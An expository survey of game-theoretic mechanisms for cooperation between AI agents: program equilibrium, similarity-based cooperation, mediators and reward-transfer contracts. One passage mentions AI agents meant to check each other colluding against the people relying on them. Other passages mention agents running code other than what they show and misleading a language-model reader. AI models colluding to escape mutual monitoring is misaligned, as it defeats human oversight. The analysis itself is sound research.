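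Small changes to the rule can reverse the result. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Two copies of it defect, even though its rule sounds more generous than DupocBot's, because the four steps above now apply to the statement that they defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two programs meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Their argument swaps "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, which turns each program into the other and leaves the length of every proof unchanged. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions, and since no program exploits DupocBot, CupodBot is exploited.

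Even specialists can misjudge how such rules behave. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. They expected it to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues showed that it defects against every program if its limit on proof length is high enough.

The proof searches are also far too long to run, so Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about what the programs would do, using about 159,000 lines of a language that lets a computer check each proof. They determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be.

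A program can also run the other program to see what it does. If both programs always do this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually ends in an outright cooperation, which every program in the chain copies. At ε = 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average. Against this program, one that always defects gets 3 points with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. At ε = 0.1 that is 1.2, well below the 2 points from cooperating.

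### The commitment folk theorem

An agent that submits a program makes a conditional commitment. In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved that conditional commitments can sustain in equilibrium any feasible and individually rational payoffs of a two-player game. Lin and colleagues describe the same result for programs that read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are the payoffs that patient agents can sustain by repeating the game, but agents that make conditional commitments can reach them in a single round.

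The theorem also covers unattractive equilibria. For example, two programs could commit the first agent to cooperating and the second to cooperating with 60% probability, with both defecting if either owner submits a different program. The first agent then gets 1.2 points on average and the second 2.4, the same unequal split as in the five-round cycle described earlier. In some other games, commitment also allows threats that leave everyone worse off than in the base game.

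### Cooperating with a similar policy

Agents rarely see each other's full code, and a neural network cannot easily take another network of the same size as its input. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) therefore gives each agent a single number that measures how differently the two policies make the decision at hand. A mediator could supply this number, or the agents could infer their similarity from evidence such as a shared code base.

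In their main example, each owner chooses only a threshold θ. The agent cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ and defects otherwise. The observed difference is

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z,

where Z is noise, drawn separately for each agent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the true difference is 1/4. The first agent then cooperates when Z is at most 1/4, which has a probability of 1/4, and the second when Z is at most 1/2, which has a probability of 1/2.

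The payoffs depend on a number G. An agent that cooperates gives the other agent G points, and an agent that defects gives itself 1 point. The payoffs used so far have G = 2, while Oesterheld and colleagues use G = 3 in their example.

If both thresholds are 1, both agents cooperate for certain and get G each. Suppose the first owner lowers its threshold by a small amount d. The true difference becomes d, so the first agent cooperates only if d + Z ≤ 1 − d, which has a probability of 1 − 2d. The second agent cooperates if d + Z ≤ 1, which has a probability of 1 − d. The first agent's expected payoff is now

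2d + G(1 − d) = G − (G − 2)d.

If one agent lowers its threshold from 1 to 1 − d, its own probability of cooperating falls twice as fast as the other agent's, because it applies a stricter threshold to a larger difference. At G = 3 its payoff is 3 − d, so lowering the threshold reduces its payoff. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, since it only makes the other agent defect more often. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to use a threshold of 1.

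At G = 2, the thresholds still form an equilibrium, but only because of a tie. If the first owner lowers its threshold to 1/2, its agent always defects and its expected payoff stays at exactly 2, while the other agent's drops from 2 to 0.5. If G is below 2, lowering the threshold raises the first agent's payoff, so cooperation is no longer stable. CliqueBot supports cooperation for any G above 1, so replacing the code with a noisy number narrows the range of G for which cooperation is stable.

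If the noise is twice as large, owners can double their thresholds and get the same results. The shape of the noise matters more. If the noise has no upper limit, as with a bell curve, no finite threshold guarantees cooperation, and full cooperation is not an equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for G = 2 and noise with a single peak, the equilibria are pairs of equal thresholds no higher than the peak. With a bell curve, each agent therefore cooperates at most half the time in equilibrium and gets a payoff of at most 1.5.

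### When the best equilibrium is unique

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any individually rational combination of strategies, there is some measure of difference under which the agents play it in equilibrium. The proof uses a measure that is 0 if both owners submit the designated policies and 1 otherwise. When the measure is 1, each agent plays a strategy that holds the other to its minmax payoff. The equilibria of the base game remain under any measure, because an agent can ignore the measure's value.

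Some of these measures have little to do with similarity. At G = 2, one of them supports an equilibrium in which the first agent always cooperates and the second cooperates two-thirds of the time, which gives them 4/3 and 7/3 points respectively. Under that measure, these two policies count as similar, but the first policy and an exact copy of it do not.

More natural measures exclude such results. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best equilibrium payoffs are equal for both agents, and unique, under these conditions:

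- the game is symmetric, and each agent's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other agent does;
- the measure treats the two agents alike;
- no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy of it does;
- an agent can play any strategy it likes while appearing as different as possible from the other.

An equilibrium gives both agents equal payoffs if no other equilibrium is better for both. The main idea of the proof is that if one agent earned less than the other, its owner could usually do better by submitting a copy of the other agent's policy.

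The condition on payoffs excludes many games. It holds in our Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Stag Hunt, where an agent that switches from the hare to the stag gains 1 point if the other hunts the stag and loses 1 point otherwise. Oesterheld and colleagues give another counterexample, in which cooperating agents also have to decide which of them gets the larger share. Similarity leads them to cooperate but doesn't determine who gets that share.

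A game with a unique best equilibrium can still have other equilibria. In the threshold example with G of at least 2, any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, and each agent cooperates with a probability equal to that threshold. Any two thresholds of 0 or less are also an equilibrium, in which both agents always defect. The theorem identifies the equilibrium that both owners should prefer, so they don't need to argue about which one is fair, but learning agents still have to reach it.

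### What learners needed to find cooperation

To test this, Oesterheld and colleagues built a harder one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are complicated mathematical functions. An agent cooperates to the extent that its output is close to the cooperation function and defects to the extent that it is close to the defection function. Mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of −1, and mutual defection gives each −5. The agents' policies were small neural networks with the measured difference as one of their inputs. The agents took turns learning, each adjusting its policy to get a higher payoff against the other's current policy.

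All 26 runs from random starting policies ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies is the best response to itself, but defecting is the best response to almost any other policy. A learner that starts with a random policy therefore has no incentive to begin moving toward conditional cooperation, and it is unlikely to find both the cooperative function and the right use of the difference by chance.

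Oesterheld and colleagues overcame this by pretraining each policy separately. The policy learned to maximise its payoff against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated policies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this teaches it to cooperate with copies and defect against the random policies. The objective is still selfish, and the policy cooperates with an exact copy because doing so gives it a higher payoff than defecting.

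With this preparation, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two agents' payoffs differed by 0.04 on average, in line with the uniqueness theorem. The agents cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but less once they trained against each other. Cooperation therefore has a basin of attraction in this game, but random starting policies lie outside it.

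Pretraining against random policies teaches an agent to distinguish them from copies of itself, but a real opponent may be a trained policy that is similar to the agent's and still uncooperative. Oesterheld and colleagues also tried a learning rule called LOLA, which takes account of how the other agent will learn. Agents using LOLA sometimes learned to cooperate without pretraining, but often failed to when only the random seed was changed. The researchers reran the most promising settings 20 times each, and under every setting, both agents stayed above the mutual-defection payoff for the last 5,000 steps in at most 5 runs.

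### When agents know only part of the other's program

An agent may know more about its opponent than a single number but less than its full code. For example, it may know which company built the other agent, or may have tested it on some questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief, which is a list of the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A transparency map determines which belief a program receives when it faces a given opponent. If the belief always gives probability 1 to the actual opponent, the model reduces to Tennenholtz's. If every opponent produces the same belief, each owner is in effect choosing an action in the base game.

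Some information about an opponent's program is too limited to support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both owners have "undetectable deviations", the pure equilibria (those without randomised choices) lead to the same outcomes as in the base game. An owner has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that takes a different action in the actual encounter but leaves its opponent with the same belief. An opponent that cooperates because of that belief would also cooperate with the replacement, so an owner that replaces a cooperator with a defector earns 3 instead of 2.

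Information about an opponent can support cooperation only if it changes when the opponent's behaviour in this particular encounter changes. Suppose an agent knows only how its opponent behaved on a set of test questions. If a program can tell the test from the real encounter, the opponent's owner can submit one that cooperates on the test and defects in the encounter. Knowing the opponent's manufacturer helps just as little if the same manufacturer also makes defectors.

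Duclaux and colleagues then measured how much transparency cooperation needs. They used eight programs, including DupocBot, "always cooperate" and "always defect". Each payoff is 1 point lower than in the G = 3 game, so mutual cooperation gives 2 and mutual defection gives 0. They looked for equilibria and simulated replicator dynamics, in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common.

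With full transparency, they found three groups of equilibria, one with full cooperation, one with mutual defection and one in between. Every simulated population ended up fully cooperative. DupocBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each owner submitted it with a probability of at least 1/9 in all of them.

With partial transparency, each program had a belief about its opponent's identity and a caution level α. It cooperated if, under that belief, the probability of facing an opponent it would cooperate with was at least α. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. They generated beliefs either from similarities in the programs' behavior or from similarities in their code.

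Cooperation appeared abruptly. At a caution level of 0.8, with beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

| Caution level | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
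| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table gives the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium was found. Below that level, populations mostly settled on mutual defection, but in a few narrow ranges of low transparency they cycled instead.

These results are better evidence about selection than about discovery, because the simulated populations contained all eight programs, including DupocBot, from the start. Oesterheld and colleagues' networks, by contrast, had to learn conditional cooperation from scratch. The sharp threshold also depends on an assumption about how the unsolved pairings turn out. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

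Duclaux and colleagues don't regard this cooperation as desirable, because they have in mind AI agents that are supposed to check on one another. If those agents cooperate, they are colluding against the people who rely on the checks, so a designer would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

### Policies written as code

Program equilibrium assumes that agents can understand each other's policies, which is hard when those policies are neural networks. A network's weights are a long list of numbers with no readable structure, and different lists can produce the same behaviour. Lin and colleagues therefore had agents write their policies as ordinary source code and used a language model to read it. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) with publishing this basic idea first.

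In Lin and colleagues' method, the language model receives the opponent's current code and writes a policy in response. It revises the policy using written feedback on how much the policy earned and whether the code ran correctly. The agents take turns doing this, each responding to the other's latest code. Lin and colleagues report that the method solved several standard coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a grid world in which agents have to work together to collect food.

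This shows that agents can learn policies that take another agent's policy into account, but not that doing so solves a social dilemma. In coordination games such as Stag Hunt, the good outcome is typically already an equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, taking turns to respond in this way could undo cooperation. Suppose one agent submits DupocBot. Its opponent can get at most 2 points, and the simplest program that achieves this is "always cooperate". But the first agent's best response to that program is to defect, after which the opponent defects too. Cooperation lasts only if the opponent also chooses a conditional program, which at that point earns it no more than "always cooperate".

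Using a language model as the reader also gives up DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation, which holds because DupocBot never acts on a false proof. Formal methods cannot offer the same guarantee for arbitrary code, since no general procedure can determine how every program will behave. A language model can make a reasonable guess about most programs, but an owner could write code that misleads it.

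### Altered code and false readings

All these mechanisms assume that an agent's information about its opponent is true. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that program equilibrium has problems when agents can't fully inspect the code or when an owner can change it after inspection.

A calculation shows how reliable the information has to be. Suppose an owner shows CliqueBot's code but runs "always defect", and the deception works with probability s. The agent gets 3 if it works and 1 if it doesn't, an average of 1 + 2s, so cheating is worthwhile if it works more than half the time.

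Similarity-based cooperation has the same weakness. Oesterheld and colleagues consider agents that can sometimes make the other agent observe a difference of 0. If this works with probability s, an agent that always defects expects 1 + Gs, compared with G from cooperating. Defecting is therefore better when s is above 1/2 for G = 2, or above 2/3 for G = 3.

Hardware can make cheating harder. Schlegel and Sun describe trusted execution environments, isolated parts of a processor that can give outsiders cryptographic evidence of which code is running inside them. The evidence is not perfect, because researchers have found ways to attack these environments, for example by exploiting the timing of memory access. This evidence suits CliqueBot, which only has to check whether two programs are the same. It is less useful when the other agent is an unfamiliar neural network, because knowing which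 network is running isn't enough to tell how it will act.

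## Mediators that agents may choose to use

CliqueBot lets agents cooperate in a single round, but they have to read each other's code. They can get the same result without reading any code if a third party that both trust can act for them. Such a third party is called a mediator. Each agent can still cooperate or defect on its own, and it now has a third option, which is to delegate its decision. The mediator's plan is public:

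- if both agents delegate, it cooperates for both;
- if only one agent delegates, it defects for that agent.

The payoffs are the same as in the game with CliqueBot, with delegation in CliqueBot's place:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual delegation, like two copies of CliqueBot, is a socially optimal added equilibrium. When both agents delegate, each gets a payoff of 2, and an agent that switches gets at most 1.

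Delegating also weakly dominates defecting, meaning that it never earns less, and here it earns 1 point more against an agent that delegates. An agent therefore does better to delegate if there is any chance that the other will, whereas with grim trigger that chance had to be above one in four at δ = 0.8.

Mutual defection nevertheless remains an equilibrium, because an agent that delegates alone still gets only 1.

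### Stability against groups

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced mediators of this kind in 2006. In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, Tennenholtz illustrates them with a Prisoner's Dilemma and stresses that the mediator is reliable but can't force anyone to use it. In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues define a mediator as a list of joint plans, one for each group of agents that might delegate to it. A plan can include chance, so the mediator can draw lots among the group's members. If it is an equilibrium for every agent to delegate, the result is a mediated equilibrium.

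The mediator has to act for the agents rather than just advise them. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent advised to cooperate earns 1 point more by defecting. An agent that delegates gives up that choice, and if an agent refuses to delegate, the mediator changes how it acts for the others.

Monderer and Tennenholtz wanted a strong equilibrium, a concept from Robert Aumann's 1959 work, in which no group of any size can change its policies together so that every member gains. A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by one agent acting alone. Mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium, because both agents gain by switching to cooperation together. Mutual delegation is one, since no outcome in the table gives both agents more than 2.

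Strong equilibria are rare without a mediator. Tennenholtz reports two results for symmetric games, in which all agents have the same options and payoffs. First, a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible welfare exists if the game is "balanced", which roughly means that the agents could divide the total payoff so that no group would do better on its own. Second, if k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k) divides the number of agents, some mediator can achieve the highest welfare in such a way that no group of at most k agents can gain by deviating. This covers groups of up to three when there are six agents, because 3! = 6, but only single agents when there are five, because 2! = 2 does not divide 5.

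### A mediator that learns

These results assume that someone already knows the right plan. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) instead trained the mediator with reinforcement learning while the agents were also learning. They call it a Markov mediator because it works in Markov games, where each action can change the situation the agents face next.

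Before acting, a Markov mediator observes which agents have delegated to it and what those agents observe. Its reward is the sum of the delegating agents' rewards. It learns a policy for every possible group of delegating agents, so it can still act when some agents refuse to delegate. The agents still learn only from their own rewards, with delegation as one extra action.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, agents without a mediator cooperated less than 1% of the time. When a mediator was available, they delegated to it about 96% of the time, and it cooperated on behalf of both in about 98% of those cases.

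It is harder to get three agents to delegate to a mediator than two. Take the public goods game described earlier, in which the agents' contributions are doubled and shared equally. If all three contribute 1 point, each gains 1. If only two contribute, each contributor gains 1/3 and the third agent gains 4/3. A mediator that maximises its members' total gain will make them contribute as soon as two agents delegate. The third agent then does better by refusing to delegate, since it gains 4/3 instead of 1.

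Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two constraints to the mediator's training:

- an agent that delegates must expect at least as much as it would get by staying out (incentive compatibility);
- an agent that stays out must expect no more than it would get by delegating (encouragement).

The mediator enforces the constraints with adjustable weights. If members would do better outside, it gives their individual rewards more weight. If outsiders would do worse by joining, it counts their rewards against its own objective. The weights keep changing during training until the constraints roughly hold.

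In the three-agent game, when two agents delegate, the mediator's best plan is to contribute for them only 75% of the time. The third agent then expects 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 by staying out, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time. Ivanov and colleagues also tried groups of ten agents, with contributions doubled, and 25 agents, with contributions multiplied by five. The table gives average rewards, scaled so that 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation.

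| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mediator** | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **Mediator without constraints** | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| **Mediator with constraints** | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Ivanov and colleagues deny that the encouragement constraint punishes outsiders, because the members only cooperate less often when the group is incomplete. For the outsider, this differs little from punishment, since its expected gain falls from 4/3 to 1 when the mediator withholds contributions that would also have benefited the members.

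The mediator's power also depends on the commitment window, which is the number of steps for which an agent delegates at a time. In one experiment, agents A and B played a game with two different rounds. Mutual defection gave each agent 0 in either round. Mutual cooperation gave A −1 and B 4 in the first round, and gave each agent 2 in the second. When agents could delegate one round at a time, A delegated in about 1% of first rounds. When delegation covered both rounds, A delegated 99% of the time, because cooperating in both gave it −1 + 2 = 1, more than the 0 from mutual defection.

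A ten-turn public goods game showed a similar effect. With three agents and a window of one turn, the constrained mediator reached a reward of 0.478. With a window covering the whole game, it reached 0.986, and even the unconstrained mediator reached 0.963. A longer window allows more cooperation because agents can't leave halfway.

Ivanov and colleagues deliberately chose games in which they already knew the best outcome, so the experiments tested whether a mediator could make cooperation worthwhile for the agents, not whether it could discover how to cooperate in a complicated environment.

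### Leaving no delegating agent worse off

When only one agent delegates, the mediator in the three-by-three game defects on its behalf. Defecting is both the harshest response to the agent that refused and the best move for the delegator, so the delegator loses nothing by punishing. In most games, punishing a refuser also hurts the agents that punish it.

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a restaurant booking platform. If one agent refuses to delegate, a punishing mediator sends all its members to that agent's restaurant, where most of them can't get a table. While agents are still experimenting, someone will nearly always refuse, so delegating becomes unattractive.

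Their alternative asks each agent for two things: an action, and whether it wants to delegate. The Pareto mediator then works as follows.

1. It calculates what each agent would get from the submitted actions.
2. It keeps the actions of agents that did not delegate.
3. If at least two agents delegated, it looks for new actions for them that leave none of them with less than in step 1.
4. Among these, it picks the actions with the highest total payoff for the delegating agents.

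In our Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both agents submit "defect" and delegate. Those actions would give them 1 point each, so the mediator replaces the actions with mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each. If one agent submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the second would get 3 points, more than in any other outcome, so the mediator changes nothing. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to submit "defect" and delegate, but it is also an equilibrium for both to defect without delegating.

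With two agents, delegating a given action never earns less than playing it without delegating. If the other agent hasn't delegated, delegating makes no difference, and if it has, step 3 ensures that neither agent earns less by delegating. With three or more agents, this guarantee can fail, because an agent may do better by leaving the others to cooperate without it.

McAleer and colleagues also claim that, in two-agent games, any equilibrium without randomised choices in which both delegate has at least as much welfare as any such equilibrium of the base game. That holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in general, as this game shows:

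| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 | 11, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |

Bottom and Middle form an equilibrium of the base game with a welfare of 10. But if the agents submit Top and Left and both delegate, no other outcome gives the first agent at least 6 and the second at least 1, so the mediator keeps those actions, with a welfare of 7. If the first agent submits Bottom instead, the mediator moves them to (5, 5), and the first agent gets 5 instead of 6. If the second submits Middle instead, the mediator maximises the total by choosing (11, 0), and the second agent gets 0 instead of 1. Neither gains by changing, so they stay at a welfare of 7. The published proof overlooks that the mediator guarantees each agent only its payoff from the submitted actions and may divide any further gains unequally.

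McAleer and colleagues simulated simple learners playing games with random payoffs, and the Pareto mediator did well. The punishing mediator did equally well with two agents and two actions, but fell further behind as the number of agents or actions increased.

Another experiment used Cleanup, a grid world where two agents eat apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Agents could delegate at the start for the whole episode. With the Pareto mediator, they learned to delegate every time, and both the average reward and the worse-off agent's reward were much higher than without a mediator. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator. In this experiment, the Pareto mediator played a cooperative policy trained in advance on the sum of rewards, without checking that each agent would gain, so the experiment did not test step 3.

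McAleer and colleagues use "preserving autonomy" to mean that agents can always choose their own action, which protects them if the mediator misjudges what they want. They simulated bookings at 300 restaurants, using preferences estimated from real reviews. When the estimates were accurate, the mediator achieved almost as much welfare as a planner that assigned everyone a restaurant. When hidden personal tastes mattered more than the estimates, the planner sent many agents to places they didn't like. The mediator did much better than the planner, and still better than no mediator, because agents it would have served badly could refuse.

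### Asking an agent to lose

A mediator that maximises welfare will sometimes make one agent worse off so that others gain more. Ivanov and colleagues tested this by giving the second agent in our Prisoner's Dilemma an extra action, "sacrifice", which gives the first agent 5 and the second 0, the outcome with the highest welfare. When both agents delegated, the unconstrained mediator learned to choose this action in 85% of cases. The second agent responded by almost never delegating, and both agents ended up defecting.

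Under the constraints, a mediator can reach a welfare of at most 4.5, by alternating equally between mutual cooperation and sacrifice. The first agent then expects 3.5 and the second expects 1, the same as from mutual defection. The trained mediator chose cooperation 60% of the time and sacrifice 40%, which gives the first agent about 3.2 and the second about 1.2. Both agents delegated at least 98% of the time. Ivanov and colleagues call their mediator fair because agents get at least what they would get on their own. This standard allows the first agent to receive over 90% of the gain relative to mutual defection, as it does here.

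Agents may accept a sacrifice more readily if a mediator chooses at random who makes it. Davis and colleagues describe a game in which each agent sends a job to one of two machines. The first has no cost unless everyone uses it, in which case each job costs 1. The second always costs slightly more than 1. Ten selfish agents would all use the first machine, at a cost of 1 each. A mediator can instead send one job, picked at random, to the second machine, which lowers each agent's expected cost to about 0.1. If any agent refuses to use the mediator, the mediator sends all its members' jobs to the first machine, and the agent that refused faces a cost of at least 1. The agent whose job is picked could lower its cost slightly by backing out afterwards, so its delegation has to be binding.

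Drawing lots helps less when the agents differ. In another example by Davis and colleagues, a job of size 1 and a job of size 2.41 share a fast and a slow machine, and delays grow with the load. Welfare is highest if the small job uses the slow machine, where its delay is 3.83. But its delay on the fast machine is never more than 3.41, whatever the large job does, so it would do better by refusing a mediator that always sent it to the slow one. In the best mediated equilibrium, the total delay weighted by job size is 21% above the optimum.

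### Who controls the mediator

Agents can refuse a mediator, which limits what it can demand of them, but they rarely decide what it maximises. Ivanov and colleagues and McAleer and colleagues both had their mediators maximise the sum of payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues instead let language models propose mediators and vote on them.

On the restaurant platform, an agent that refuses a punishing mediator can end up worse off than if no mediator existed. The Pareto mediator is not designed to punish agents that refuse it, but its guarantee covers only agents that delegate.

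Agents must also trust the mediator to follow its plan. Suppose that when both agents delegate, the mediator secretly favours the second with probability s, defecting for it while cooperating for the first. The first agent then expects 2(1 − s) points, which is more than the 1 point from defecting if s is below 1/2. It may therefore keep delegating even if it knows the mediator is biased.

If the mediator makes even small errors, delegating may no longer weakly dominate defecting. Suppose it mistakenly cooperates for a lone delegator with probability e. Against a defector, that agent gets 1 − e, whereas it would get 1 by defecting. The trained mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma made this mistake about 1% of the time.

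A mediator's power also depends on what it knows. The Pareto mediator sees every submitted action before it acts, including the actions of agents that declined to use it. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compare mediators with different information and identify a class that can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against deviations by groups of agents.

Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, object to relying on a central, altruistic third party. In their method, each agent proposes its own next action, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If every agent commits, the proposals become binding. Otherwise, all of them choose freely. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma under these rules, and report higher returns than with a trained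 mediator. No third party has to choose a welfare function, but something must still enforce the commitments, as the environment does in their experiments.

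## Contracts that transfer reward between agents

Mediators and joint commitments determine what agents do, so an agent agrees only if the actions themselves benefit it. This rules out some good outcomes. In Cleanup, the grid world with apples and a polluted river, two agents do well collectively if one cleans while the other eats. But the cleaner earns nothing, so it would refuse to commit to cleaning. A contract solves this problem by letting the eater transfer some of its reward to the cleaner.

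In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let reinforcement learners agree to contracts that transfer reward between them, an approach they called formal contracting. The contracts change the reward for each action but leave the agents free to choose what to do.

### How a contract works

1. One agent, the proposer, proposes a contract. This is a rule that fixes how much reward passes between the agents for each combination of situation and actions. It can also include a payment on signing. The transfers always add up to zero.
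2. All agents vote, and a single refusal is enough to reject the contract.
3. If everyone accepts, the agents play the game with the transfers added to their rewards. If anyone refuses, they play the base game with its usual rewards.

In our Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the contract makes each agent that defects pay the other 1.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
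|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 rather than 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever the other agent does. As with the planner's fines, any transfer above 1 point has this effect. Selfish agents also have a reason to accept the contract, because they each get 2 points with it and 1 without it. Since neither agent then defects, no points are transferred.

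Agents can refuse a contract, unlike the planner's fines. If they do, they receive the base game's payoffs, so contracting fits the definition of an enlarged game.

Payments also allow some outcomes that a mediator can't reach. In the earlier game where the second agent could "sacrifice" to give the first agent 5 points and itself 0, a mediator that left neither agent worse off than under mutual defection could reach a welfare of at most 4.5. With a contract, the second agent can sacrifice every time in return for a payment of at least 1 point, and welfare reaches 5.

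### Why the proposer chooses the best outcome

Christoffersen and colleagues' main theorem applies to games in which all agents see the full state. If the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the contracting game is socially optimal. The proof depends on what the proposer can gain, as the Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates.

The first step is an upper bound. The other agent can refuse and get 1 point from mutual defection, so it won't accept a contract that leaves it with less. The agents can produce at most 4 points together, so the proposer can get at most 3. In general, the proposer's value is at most

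W* − Σ vⱼ,

where W* is the highest possible welfare, vⱼ is what agent j gets after a refusal, and the sum covers every agent except the proposer.

Some contract reaches this bound. The proposer can combine the 1.5-point penalty for defecting with a signing fee of 1 point from the other agent. Both agents then cooperate, and the proposer gets 3 and the other agent 1. For larger games, the proof uses a contract that penalizes any departure from a socially optimal policy so heavily that no agent departs from it. The proposer prefers an optimal contract because lower welfare would leave it with less after the others receive what they could get by refusing.

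The last step is to show that in equilibrium the other agent accepts a signing fee of exactly 1 point, even though it gets 1 point whether it accepts or refuses. It would strictly prefer to accept any fee below 1. If it refused at exactly 1, the proposer could always do a little better by raising the fee closer to 1, for example from 0.9 to 0.99, and would have no best choice. An equilibrium requires a best choice, so the other agent must accept.

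### What happens to mutual defection

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under grim trigger and mediators, because an agent can't improve on it by acting alone. With a contract, the proposer can improve on it by making a definite offer before anyone plays. The other agent then chooses between accepting, which gives it 2 points, and refusing, which gives it 1.

Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, as Tewolde and colleagues observed. If one agent refuses every contract and then defects, the other gets at most 1 point and loses nothing by doing the same. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because the refusal is an empty threat. An agent that received a profitable offer would accept it.

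However, the proof assumes that each agent's vote decides whether a contract passes, and the formal model doesn't include this assumption. In the model, all agents, including the proposer, vote at the same time. If two agents both refuse every contract, neither can change the result by changing its own vote, so refusing and then defecting is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The assumption holds if the agents vote one after another, or if there are only two agents and the proposal counts as the proposer's vote. The missing assumption may matter less for learners that explore, because if one agent sometimes accepts at random, the other has a reason to vote for contracts it likes.

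### What contracting requires

The contract has to be based on information that shows which agent deviated. In the general theorem, it can depend on every agent's action. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a simpler contract, based only on the current state and the next one, is enough if different agents' deviations lead to distinguishable next states. If two agents could have caused the same damage, the states don't show which of them should lose reward.

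Only one agent may propose contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues give the example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the first agent keeps the right to propose only while it cooperates and the second defects. Once that pattern ends, the second agent makes the proposals and can take the gains. The first agent therefore prefers a contract that maintains this unequal outcome, which gives a welfare of 3 points a round in our payoffs instead of 4. The theorem still holds if the same agent proposes repeatedly.

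Someone must also enforce the payments. In the model an agent can't break a contract, because the environment changes its reward directly. Agents with separate owners would need a court, money held in escrow or some other way to collect what they are owed.

A sole proposer takes the whole gain from cooperation, as in the split of 3 points to 1. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who care about fairness limit the size of transfers, but this may rule out the contracts that reach the highest welfare. Agreeing on a fairer split is part of the wider problem of choosing between equilibria.

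Finally, there are too many possible contracts for a learner to search, so a designer has to choose a small family of contracts that reward the right behavior. In one such family, agents exchange a fixed share of all their reward, which requires little knowledge of the game. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) investigates how large this share has to be. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is the same as the one for the weight a prosocial agent puts on its partner's payoff, so each agent must hand over more than a third of its reward.

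### Gifts without commitment

An agent can also give reward away without a contract. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) studied an extra action, introduced by Lupu and Precup in 2020, that lets an agent give part of its reward to the others. They proved that adding this action to a single-round game does not change the equilibria in which no agent randomises its choices.

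Agents choose their gifts and their actions at the same time, so a gift can't affect what the others do. Giving away g points lowers the giver's reward by g whatever the others do, so the giver is always better off keeping the points. Waiting to see whether the other agent cooperates doesn't help if the game ends there, because the giver then has nothing to gain from making the gift. A contract avoids this problem by committing the agents to the payment before they act.

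This result covers only single-round games, though Christoffersen and colleagues cite it as showing that gifts can't change a game's equilibria. Wang and colleagues note that gifts can create new equilibria in repeated games, where an agent can make its later behaviour depend on whether it received a gift.

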